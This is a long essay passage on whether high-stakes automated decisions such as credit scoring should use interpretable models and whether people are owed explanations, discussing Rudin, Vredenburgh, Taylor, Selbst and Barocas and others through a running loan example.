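Durán and Jongsma's case against add-on explanations does not apply to models that people can understand without them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for using such models when a mistake could seriously harm someone. She agrees that adding a second program to explain an opaque model can't make it trustworthy. If the explanations are right 90% of the time, one decision in ten gets a false account. A program whose explanations were always right could replace the original model.

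Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks this requirement is too strict. People assess a judge's sentence by what she believed and was trying to achieve, without knowing what happened in her brain. Zerilli argues that similar explanations can often show whether a machine's decision is justified, provided they match how the system behaves. That condition would have been hard to check in the pneumonia case, because an explanation that left out the asthma pattern could have sounded reasonable.

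Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its developer keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model that the CORELS algorithm produced from records in Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to COMPAS's.

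The short model is also easier to use properly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and can consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, though, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. So the comparison is good evidence against secret and needlessly long scores, but it doesn't show that simple models can match inscrutable ones.

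Rudin has a more general argument for that. Let *L*(*f*) be the error rate of a model *f*, and let *f*\* be the most accurate model available. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is almost as good, meaning that

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε

for some small margin ε. If the set contains many very different models, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why sets of about equally accurate models should be common. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no application form could reveal. This randomness, or noise, makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts have to use simpler kinds of model to predict new cases well. Many models then perform about equally. Simple functions can also approximate complicated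 ones, much as a smooth curve can follow a slightly jagged line.

The argument makes a simple and accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one, because every model in a large set could still be complicated. The size of ε also matters, since even a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 extra mistakes among 100,000 patients.

Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Neither rule would force anyone to use a less accurate model, so both are much easier to defend than a complete ban on opaque models.

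### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables in which each column records something meaningful, such as age or income. Other researchers still expect understandable models to be less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes simple models as often having modest or low accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. Recent tests on tables suggest that the loss of accuracy is usually small but not zero.

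*XNNTab* (2025) introduces a readable model and compares it with opaque ones on seven tables of data, using a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight. The new model scored highest on one table, came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on five, and was 0.064 behind on the other. Much simpler models sometimes did far worse. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.36 and the best opaque model scored 0.97. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate but the loss of accuracy from choosing a readable one was limited.

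People who introduce a method may unintentionally choose comparisons that favour it, so a general benchmark is a useful check. *TabArena* (2025) includes the explainable boosting machine, the same additive type of model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Its best version had an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players, of 1292, against 1569 for the leading opaque model, which means the leader should win on about 83% of tables. Elo measures how often one model beats another, not by how much, so the differences in accuracy could be small, but the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that understandable models lose no accuracy at all.

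The opaque models have also improved. In the October 2026 rankings in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the top performers on 51 tables were large models that had learned general methods of prediction in advance. Linear models came near the bottom of the 37 methods. These results are weak evidence against Rudin, because she considers linear models too simple for most problems and because the rankings did not include the explainable boosting machine.

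Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, try to combine the accuracy of an opaque model with the interpretability of a simple one. For each new case, an opaque model picks out similar past cases, and their method uses these to fit a simple weighted sum that makes the final prediction. Over 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model, and it beat CatBoost, a strong conventional method, in 266 of them. A borrower could see exactly how much her income added to her score, but not why the opaque model had compared her with those particular people. The weights would also be different for the next applicant, so the method only partly satisfies someone who wants to know the rules.

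Readable models also take work to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a table's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. An organisation may therefore have to try several, and methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. But the effort of understanding a model can be worthwhile. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and make larger improvements.

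The case is weaker for images and text, where Rudin accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the answer has little noise and there is less reason to expect many equally good models. Rudin's earlier paper describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the opaque network the researchers developed it from.

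A birdwatcher can check that comparison because she knows what a sparrow's head looks like. Before the retina studies, an eye doctor could not have checked a comparison of two patches of retina, because nobody knew how a woman's differed from a man's. A readable design therefore helps least when a pattern goes furthest beyond what people know. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They want lawmakers to face that choice openly, which seems better than assuming a suitable simple model must exist.

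### Patterns without a story

Even a three-line model can contain a pattern that no one can explain. Rudin's proposals would not exclude such a model, since they concern whether people can follow it. The legal scholars who favour a restrictive rule also want people to be able to explain why the model's patterns hold.

In Grimmelmann and Westreich's example, job performance differs between a protected group and everyone else, so a model could use musical taste just to detect group membership. They require the employer to show that it doesn't. This is sensible, since a rejected applicant can't easily investigate the employer's data.

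Kim asks for a meaningful link between each feature and the outcome. Nobody can be sure that such a link exists between installing a web browser and staying in a job. Selbst and Barocas report that she argues for readable models because they at least let people discuss whether it is acceptable to rely on a given behaviour, which people can't do when the model is inscrutable.

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez similarly argues that before state officials act against someone, they should have a plausible story that accounts for the facts, and that a high probability from a machine is not enough. An example from Paul Ohm, another legal scholar, shows why this requirement is appealing. Ohm imagines police who can tell from people's hairstyles or how far apart they walk which group in a park is likely to cause trouble. The prediction might be right, but the people in the park would have no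 idea what they had done to attract suspicion.

Selbst and Barocas reply that a pattern nobody can explain may still have a real cause. For example, years of singing in choirs might affect both a person's taste in music and how well she works in a team. If the employer hasn't thought of this, it will fail Grimmelmann and Westreich's test even though its model has nothing to do with group membership. As a more direct remedy, Selbst and Barocas suggest giving the model better information about applicants until group membership no longer helps to predict performance. Musical taste then can't be useful merely as a sign of someone's group, whether or not anyone can explain why it predicts performance.

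Requiring patterns to be causal would not make them intuitive either. A person's behavior can depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things at once, and a careful experiment can uncover a cause as strange as any correlation.

People can also easily explain patterns that are false or misleading. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and found that it relied mostly on whether there was snow in the background. Most people can see at once that snow is not part of a wolf, and that the wolf photographs probably had more snow because wolves often live in snowy places. But huskies in snow would have been just as easy to explain. While writing about the example, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

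In this example, the intuition that snow is not part of an animal was reliable, and it was enough to show that the model had learned a shortcut, whichever animal was standing in the snow. The intuitive explanation of why the snow was there was unreliable and added very little.

An executive at the company involved explained the browser pattern, too, saying that workers who installed another browser had made "an active choice". That sounds reasonable but is not evidence. Caruana and colleagues were more careful when their pneumonia model showed a small jump in risk at age 67. They suggested that retirement might have changed patients' activity or health insurance, but said the jump could also be an accident of the data. For another odd jump, at 86, they proposed training the model on a different sample to see whether it recurred, which is a better test than asking whether anyone can think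 of a reason.

A convincing story about why a pattern holds is useful evidence only if people find such stories more often for real patterns than for flukes. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 100 strange patterns are real, and that people can find a convincing story for 80% of the real ones and 60% of the flukes. If they keep only the patterns with a story, they will keep 40 real patterns and 30 flukes. Requiring a story would then raise the share of real patterns from 50% to only 57%, while rejecting ten real ones.

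### When the restriction is worth its cost

The objection about lost discoveries matters more in some cases than others because, as with the biopsy, how sure people need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a correct prediction would do good, they should be at least 90% sure that the pattern will hold when they act on it. A shop forecasting umbrella sales can be much less sure, because a bad forecast only leaves it with too many umbrellas.

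A defender of the restrictive rule can therefore say that losing some true patterns is acceptable in medicine or policing. But this doesn't show that people should demand an explanation. If they can safely test a pattern under the conditions in which they will use it, they will learn more from a good test than from a plausible explanation. London's argument for relying on proven treatments applies here, and requiring an explanation as well would only deprive patients of something that works.

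The pneumonia case is different because nobody could safely run the necessary test. Lenders face a milder version of this problem, since an applicant they refuse never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid. When people can't tell from the records what would happen under a new decision, they have to rely on background knowledge, and it is reasonable to leave out a pattern that nobody can check against that knowledge.

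The proposals of Kim and of Grimmelmann and Westreich apply only to models that may disadvantage a protected group, so they would also prevent fewer discoveries than a general ban. A company could still study the browser pattern and use it in a model that had no such effect.

The hospital could exclude a pattern like the imagined link between skin cancer and surviving pneumonia from admission decisions while someone searched the medical records to check whether patients with skin cancer had received extra care. This check would not require a theory of how skin cancer could protect the lungs.

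## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

A lender can test a strange pattern more safely than a hospital can. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who applies for a year, then counts who has repaid. Among applicants with a certain level of income and debt, 14% of those who typed their names with capital letters default, compared with 28% of those who used only lower case. Berg and colleagues found a similar gap among customers of the German furniture shop. Nobody at the bank can explain the pattern, but it holds up on new applicants, so the bank adds it to the model. The bank then refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%, the threshold that counted borrowers' losses as well as the lender's own. Anna typed her name in lower case, so her predicted risk is 28% and she doesn't get the loan. Most applicants use capitals, so without the pattern the bank would have put her risk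 not far above 14% and lent her the money.

The bank tested the pattern for the exact decision it meant to make, and its threshold is fair to borrowers. Someone who thinks reliability is enough will find little to object to, but a correct decision can still wrong the person it is about. A court that convicts a guilty man without letting him speak treats him badly, even though its verdict is right. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports that the philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie hold that defendants should have a chance to be heard even when the court doesn't need to hear them to get the answer right.

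If the bank had refused Anna because her income was too low, she could have shown that it had misread her payslip, or told it about a new job, and it would be clear why those facts mattered. Suppose instead that she typed in lower case because her hand was in plaster. Her injury is a good reason to reconsider if the pattern exists because careless people are careless about both typing and debts, but it may be irrelevant if the pattern has some other cause. Since nobody knows why the pattern holds, neither Anna nor the bank can tell which facts would be good grounds for changing the decision.

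### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model that scored its teachers, and the city used the scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people like Bax have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one.

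Vredenburgh follows T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what individuals and institutions may choose to do. Because such limits are a burden, they need a good justification. For a right to explanation, it has four steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy.
2. Hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
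4. The cost of giving explanations is one that nobody affected could reasonably refuse to accept.

*Informed self-advocacy* is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account when they make mistakes or act unfairly. Anna can do none of this while she doesn't know why the bank refused her. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, similarly worries that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions get in the way of people's efforts to shape their own lives.

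The interest becomes urgent in a hierarchy, where some people have the authority to make rules for others and hand out benefits and penalties. They may abuse that power or not know what the people below them need. Knowledge of the rules is also scattered among many offices, so outsiders struggle to find out what went wrong. These problems may not matter much if people can easily leave, so Vredenburgh's argument covers institutions that people can't avoid, such as courts, and those that distribute goods too important to do without.

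A bank may not owe Anna an explanation if it is one of many lenders. If the others judge borrowers differently, she can apply to them, and Vredenburgh accepts that a variety of scoring models makes detailed explanations of any one of them less important. But if every lender buys the same model, applying elsewhere won't help her. Explanations also matter more in very unequal societies, where poorer people may need credit to get an education.

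People need different explanations for different parts of self-advocacy. To object to a rule or contest a decision, they need a *normative* explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. To plan ahead, they need a *causal* explanation of what people in general can do to bring about the result the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. Neither explanation has to describe how the model calculated a particular score.

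People may need to know the reasons for a decision in order to recognize and challenge unfairness, though critics may say that evidence of unfairness would do just as well. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. All of the applications involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. After a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score was worth complaining about. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her for her credit score can object that the score is a poor sign of trustworthiness only if she also knows that the employer treats it as one.

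Vredenburgh wants people to be able to demand explanations, because an institution that can choose when to explain itself keeps the power that a right to explanation should limit. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes experiments by Alex Chan that support this. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute, they avoided explanations that might confront them with discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. Participants with different incentives differed in how much they avoided explanations, but this gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so they did not simply dislike extra information. Applicants can't count on loan officers to pass on explanations if the officers won't look at them.

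### What an explanation would do for Anna

Suppose that paying off a credit card would lower the risk for people like Anna from 28% to 24%. The bank can give her this true causal explanation without mentioning capital letters, and she can pay off the card, come back next year and get the loan.

If the bank did mention the lower-case letters, Anna could retype the form and bring her predicted risk down to 14% in a minute, without becoming any more likely to repay. Lower-case typing is a *proxy*, a feature that a model uses because it correlates with something else. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations partly because they encourage people to change what matters instead of the proxy. But an explanation that leaves out the typing also prevents Anna from objecting to it. She needs to know about the typing to hold the bank to account, but disclosing it would let her and every later applicant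 get round the rule, and the pattern would soon stop predicting anything. An ordinary criterion like income has this problem much less, because it is hard to fake and having more of it helps people repay.

Partial explanations can also mislead people about what they need to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates explanations that language models give for refused requests, warns that an applicant who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, apply again and be turned down again. It recommends giving applicants every reason for an eligibility decision, or at least telling them that there is more than one.

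The last step of Vredenburgh's argument, about cost, is the hardest to establish. A short explanation may leave out what matters, while a full one may be too complicated for most people to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but be very expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain their rules in general terms and that people should have free expert help.

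A general explanation of how decisions are made is sometimes enough. An Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments assumed people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the program had handled their own case. In Indiana, a project to automate welfare decisions left people with notices of "failure to cooperate" and no caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An adviser could have helped them, and an adviser who sees many cases may also notice patterns that no single applicant could. If a dozen people with injured hands had lost loans at Anna's bank, an adviser might have spotted the connection.

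Explaining decisions in general terms works less well when the model is inscrutable. Vredenburgh suggests explaining such a model through a simpler one that gives similar outputs, but this is open to Rudin's objection that some people would get a false account. Buijsman also reviews experiments in which showing people which features had counted most, or how a different input would have changed the output, made them no better at predicting what the system would do next.

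Vredenburgh accepts that some systems can't be explained accurately in simple terms. If the stakes are high and a system imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right forbids an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If the system distributes other benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, as long as all applicants are equally well placed to use it. Vredenburgh discusses credit as an entitlement, so the stricter standard seems to apply to Anna's bank.

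### What decision-makers owe

If Anna doesn't want to appeal, apply again or campaign against the rule, an argument about self-advocacy does less to explain why the bank has wronged her. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, begin with the conduct of the decision-maker. They argue that people who make decisions about others owe them *duties of consideration*, and that opaque systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties. The duties cover both the evidence and how decision-makers get from it to a decision.

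Grant and colleagues' discussion of evidence covers accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Anna's bank does well on accuracy, but it arguably neglected evidence by never giving her a chance to mention her hand. It is harder to say whether the bank used evidence that it shouldn't have. Some languages, such as Arabic, have no capital letters, so the typing pattern might partly pick out people by where they come from, which would raise a separate question of fairness. With an inscrutable model, the bank might not know that typing had played a part, and so could not check whether it had used improper evidence.

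The practical duties extend to the rule the bank uses to turn a prediction into a decision. If the bank had refused Anna at a threshold of 10% because it counted only its own losses, it would have given her interests no weight. With a threshold of 25%, it has considered her interests, at least as those of a typical borrower.

This argument seems to explain better than Vredenburgh's why the wrong occurs before anyone asks for an explanation. But it gives Anna less, because a bank that had considered her case properly might have met its duties without telling her anything, and she would have to trust that it had. Grant and colleagues hold that such violations count heavily against opaque systems, but they don't conclude that using one is always wrong.

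Public authorities have a further reason to explain their decisions, because they can use the force of the state. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving someone reasons is part of respecting her agency, since it treats her as a person who can understand and judge what the state does to her rather than as a mere object of its power. Government loans are one of their examples, so their argument would apply to Anna if a state agency had refused her loan.

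The agency could tell her how it built and tested its model. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses someone a benefit and explains only who appointed her, which laws she works under and how carefully she avoids bias. This may be true and useful, but the person still doesn't know why she refused him in particular.

The agency could also reply that human decisions are no more transparent than those of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that the law requires an official's *motivating reasons*, the considerations that she thought justified the decision, and not an account of her brain, a point that Zerilli also makes about judges. For instance,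 if a woman who can't digest milk refuses a piece of cake because she wrongly believes that it contains milk, anyone who knows her reason and the recipe can correct her.

Officials sometimes give false reasons, even to themselves. Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit this but say that courts have ways to deal with bad faith. Their reply is strongest if everyone is held to the same standard. If a loan officer refused Anna on a hunch and could say only "my hunches are usually right", Anna would get no more of a reason than the agency gave her.

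The agency's last defence is that "this pattern predicts default" is a reason too. Officials may sometimes act on indirect reasons like this, for example when they have to decide quickly under uncertainty. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that under real uncertainty there are no further reasons to give, whereas the prediction depends on facts that make one outcome more likely than another, which the agency fails to tell Anna. This reply is less convincing than their others, because the officials don't know those facts either, so it is hard to accuse them of withholding anything.

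Even so, Sarid and Ben-Zvi claim only that leaving a decision unexplained is a moral drawback, which better decisions may outweigh. Whether they do can depend heavily on how much better the decisions are, as Anna's case shows. In the earlier loan example, a default cost nine units, and turning away a good borrower cost three, of which she bore two. Lending to 100 people like Anna would cost 28 × 9 = 252 units, and refusing them all would cost 72 × 3 = 216. The pattern therefore saves 36 units, or 0.36 for each person refused, which is less than a fifth of what a good borrower loses when she is refused. If refusing people without a proper reason harms each of them by more than 0.36 units, the agency should stop using the pattern. The case for using a pattern that picked out people with a 60% risk would be much stronger, because it would save 4.2 units per person. Anyone who thinks better decisions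 can outweigh the disrespect has to make some comparison of this kind, though some people will object that disrespect can't be measured in the same units as money.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about such decisions becoming common. The sociologist Max Weber described the modern world as "disenchanted", by which he meant that people believe they could find out how the things that govern their lives work if they wanted to. If agencies often relied on inscrutable predictions, people might come to find government mysterious again, even though its decisions were more accurate. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this a danger but don't claim that it will happen.

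### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that anyone can supply them. On a common account, naming something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. Anna would have got the loan if she had typed in capitals, so her typing partly explains the refusal. It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify even one such factor when the model is complex.

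Knowing which factors affected a decision is often not enough, either. Taylor imagines someone who can't get a mortgage because she has no long record of borrowing. She might reasonably ask why the record mattered. It could be a sign of responsible borrowing or just of wealth, and if it is just a sign of wealth, the rule may make existing inequality worse. To judge whether the rule is fair, she needs to know the reason for using it. But Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. A right to such explanations would also require far more openness from companies than anyone demanded of bank managers, so it needs a very strong justification.

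Taylor therefore rejects Vredenburgh's premise about the burden of providing explanations, and in many cases denies that the explanations exist. The objection is convincing if people are asking the model for reasons. But Vredenburgh asks the institution to justify its rules, and a bank can say why it chose to rely on a pattern. Taylor accepts that a system might have reasons by proxy in this way, but says that institutions often keep theirs hidden. That seems to be a reason to require institutions to disclose them. The objection still has some force in Anna's case, because the bank's honest answer, "it predicted default and we don't know why", may not be enough for her to judge whether the rule is fair.

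Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a lending model consistently favours the rich or makes it harder for poor people to get ahead, that is sufficient grounds to act, however the model works. A regulator could check thousands of the bank's decisions to see whether it refuses too many people who would have repaid, or treats one group much worse than another. This would protect Anna from some kinds of unfairness without anyone having to understand the pattern. But she still wouldn't know what to do differently, or whether her hand should have mattered. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can serve people's autonomy, which is the part of the problem Vredenburgh cares about most.

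### Whether a general right is the best remedy

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, dispute the premise that explanations are necessary. They consider a right to have a particular decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs a justification citizens can accept, and a right to a general account of the whole system. They argue that in most cases these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them.

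All three complaints could apply to Anna. If someone who ignores the model can decide her case afresh, she may not need to know why the model counted against her. If no one can understand how the model reached its result, the bank has no explanation to give. And an auditor with all the bank's records is more likely to find out whether the pattern works against a particular group than Anna is with a letter about her own loan.

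Karlan and Kugelberg also think that defenders of the right unfairly demand more justification for algorithms than for similar policies based on social or natural science. A town may refuse permission to build on a flood plain because of a computer simulation that the landowner could never follow, and few people think this violates her rights. Vredenburgh would partly agree, because the argument from self-advocacy applies to any opaque bureaucracy. But the landowner at least knows that the town is worried about flooding, so she can object if her plot is on a hill.

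Karlan and Kugelberg do accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, as it might be for Anna if her injury made the pattern misleading. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. That doesn't quite follow. Wrongful convictions may be rare too, but people still want every defendant to know the charge, since nobody can tell beforehand which defendants are innocent. A better argument for their view is that a fresh review might catch the same mistakes with less effort. A review would probably help Anna, provided she knew she could ask for one and the reviewer didn't simply repeat the model's answer.

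Cordasco and Véliz (2026) accept the interest in self-advocacy and argue that an explanation serves it only if it is *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and *verifiable*, meaning that other people can check it. A lender can easily meet both standards by fixing its criteria beforehand. "We lend only to people who earn at least four times the yearly repayments" is then a true explanation of a refusal, and anyone who sees the applicant's payslip can check it.

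But no one knows in advance everything that distinguishes people who will repay from people who won't. The bank has to learn this as it goes, and may end up with hundreds of weak signs that predict repayment only in combination. Cordasco and Véliz argue that in open-ended cases like this, the two standards conflict with accuracy. To guarantee explanations that are both true and checkable, the bank would have to give up some of what it had learned. People face the same trade-off, since an experienced loan officer may judge borrowers well in ways she can't put into words. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, because such a right would make decisions systematically worse. Where people are owed a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

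Like Taylor, they deny that the drawback is tolerable, but the drawback they have in mind is worse decisions. Vredenburgh hoped to avoid worse decisions by letting institutions decide with a complex model and explain with simpler rules. Cordasco and Véliz's standards rule this out whenever the simpler rules are not true of the decision, so the dispute is largely about how inaccurate an explanation can be and still be useful. A rough explanation may be enough for planning ahead, as the advice about Anna's credit card suggests, but one that leaves out the real grounds is nearly useless for contesting a decision.

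Their trade-off leaves open how much accuracy is at stake. If Anna's bank stops using the typing pattern, it loses the equivalent of four defaults for every 100 people like her. Some lenders might gladly accept that loss to be able to justify their refusals. Ignoring every sign that nobody can explain could lead to far larger losses, and would also hurt borrowers, because some good ones would be refused loans they would have received under the full model.

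### Keeping the model out of the final decision

Buijsman disagrees with people who judge by outcomes, because a more accurate model doesn't necessarily bring better decisions. Its users may ignore its good predictions or copy its bad ones, and people who can't see the reasoning behind a decision will find it harder to correct. He also disagrees with those who would ban opaque systems until someone can explain them, because explaining a decision doesn't require explaining every tool that contributed to it. A model can help as long as people make the final decision on grounds they understand.

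One of his examples, which comes from Zerilli and colleagues, is a health insurer whose system scores claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the system's help and approves many of them. Whenever the insurer rejects a claim, a person can say why. In another example, a system for hospitals suggests possible diagnoses, and tests that would help to decide between them, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results.

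If Anna's bank copied the insurer, it would approve low-risk applicants automatically and pass her to a loan officer who couldn't see her score. The officer would look at her income and debts and probably lend her the money. Anna couldn't complain about a lack of reasons, but the bank would lose the savings from using the pattern. If the officer saw the score and then looked for a respectable reason to refuse her, the bank would keep the savings, but the reason it gave Anna wouldn't be the real one.

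The arrangement also doesn't explain why Anna should have to wait and answer questions when an applicant with the same income and debts who used capitals would get her loan at once. If the officer finds a fault in Anna's finances that the other applicant shares, only Anna will suffer for it. She might well want to contest someone else's approval, though Buijsman says that approvals don't need to be contested.

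The hospital's method suits the bank better. The model could prompt the officer to ask Anna for six months of bank statements instead of refusing her. If these show missed rent payments, the bank can refuse her for a reason she can understand and dispute. If they show nothing unusual, the officer has to decide whether her predicted risk, which may still be above 25%, is reason enough to refuse her. On Buijsman's view it isn't, because nobody could explain the refusal without referring to the model. London would want to know how often people with statements like hers default.

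## The view that the model's design and the decision's merits must be justified

Anna's bank can't explain why people who type in lower case default more often, but it can explain why it chose to predict default, why it collected data on typing, and what else it considered. Selbst and Barocas think these answers are often the best evidence available, because intuition is little help with strange patterns. They therefore want developers to record their aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses the model's outputs to make decisions.

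### The choices behind a credit score

A lender's aim affects the model most directly through the *target variable*, the quantity that the model learns to predict. A lender that wants every loan repaid would predict each applicant's probability of default. One that wants to make as much money as possible would predict the profit from each applicant. If *p* is the probability of default, *g* is the lender's gain when a borrower repays, and *l* is its loss when she defaults, the expected profit is

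(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

Suppose Ben has a 5% risk of default and has compared several lenders, so he will borrow only at a low rate. The bank gains $400 if he repays and loses $3,600 if he defaults, so its expected profit is $200. Anna's risk is 28%, but she will accept a higher rate. The bank gains $2,000 if she repays and loses the same $3,600 if she defaults, so its expected profit is $432. Ben therefore ranks far ahead of Anna if the model predicts default, but behind her if it predicts profit.

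The typing pattern might count in her favour. If people who type in lower case also compare fewer lenders, a model that predicts profit could use the pattern to find customers the bank can overcharge. Someone who examined only the pattern couldn't tell whether the bank was avoiding bad loans or looking for people to overcharge, but the target variable would be a strong clue.

A lender that wants to reach people whom others overlook might also predict default, but collect different data. Selbst and Barocas note that established credit scorers tend not to pay for the extra data needed to make predictions about people on the margins of society. Competition also limits lenders' choices. Before credit scores were common, lenders worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A bank that returned to this practice would probably have to charge everyone more, and could lose customers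 to cheaper rivals.

Selbst has proposed that developers set out such choices in an *algorithmic impact statement*, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American law introduced in 1970. Developers would describe the options they rejected, give their reasons, and predict the effects of each option, including doing nothing. The public could comment on a draft. Companies may not want to reveal their strategy, so Selbst and Barocas also consider private records that a court or regulator could demand.

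Selbst and Barocas show the difference this would make with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender uses social-media data that predict default for no reason anyone can see, and journalists discover that its model disadvantages Black applicants. If the law required an intuitive link, the lead engineer could say only that "the data says so", and the lender would lose. With good records, she might show that the gap between racial groups was larger when her team left out the social-media data, or that more intuitive features worked equally well but were extremely hard or costly to measure. They don't think either answer would automatically excuse the lender, but the court could at least consider it.

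The file at Anna's bank might show that six months of bank statements predicted default as well as typing did, and that the bank rejected the statements because checking them would cost $15 per applicant. Although Anna can't dispute the correlation between typing and default, she can argue that saving $15 is a poor reason to judge people by how they type.

### What records leave out

Good records show that a team was careful, but the team may still have relied on a chance correlation. If the pneumonia model had linked skin cancer to survival, a full account of the developers' choices would not have shown whether the link was real. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with documentation.

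Records of a model's design are more useful for finding reasons to doubt the model than reasons to trust it. The strongest objection to Wu and Zhang's face classifier depended on knowing where they got the photographs. In the pneumonia project, the model was trained to predict death under usual care, but the plan was to treat some patients at home. Anyone who noticed this difference could have suspected a problem without knowing about asthma.

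Developers may also document the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that some companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but that none, as far as he knows, has allowed an independent audit of how good its predictions are. One video-assessment program, Retorio, gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Narayanan also points out that audits and impact assessments mostly concern a system's design, while explanations and appeals concern individual decisions, so even an excellent impact statement would not give Anna anyone to tell about her injured hand.

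### Whether to use a prediction at all

Even a well-documented model may be the wrong basis for a decision. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that an organisation should decide whether using a model is justified before it asks whether the model treats different groups equally. They reject the defence of opaque models that human minds are opaque too. Banks, employers and universities rarely let one person make important decisions however she likes. These institutions have rules and procedures because people are inconsistent and hard to understand, and a model that replaces those procedures may remove the protection they gave.

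One purpose of such procedures is to prevent arbitrary decisions, including those made consistently but for no good reason. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Shoe colour could predict speed, even among runners the coach has never seen, if the only local supplier sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. But a coach who doesn't know about the supplier can't tell when the rule will stop working, which could happen as soon as another shop opens. Anna's bank is in the same position, because it doesn't know what connects typing with default.

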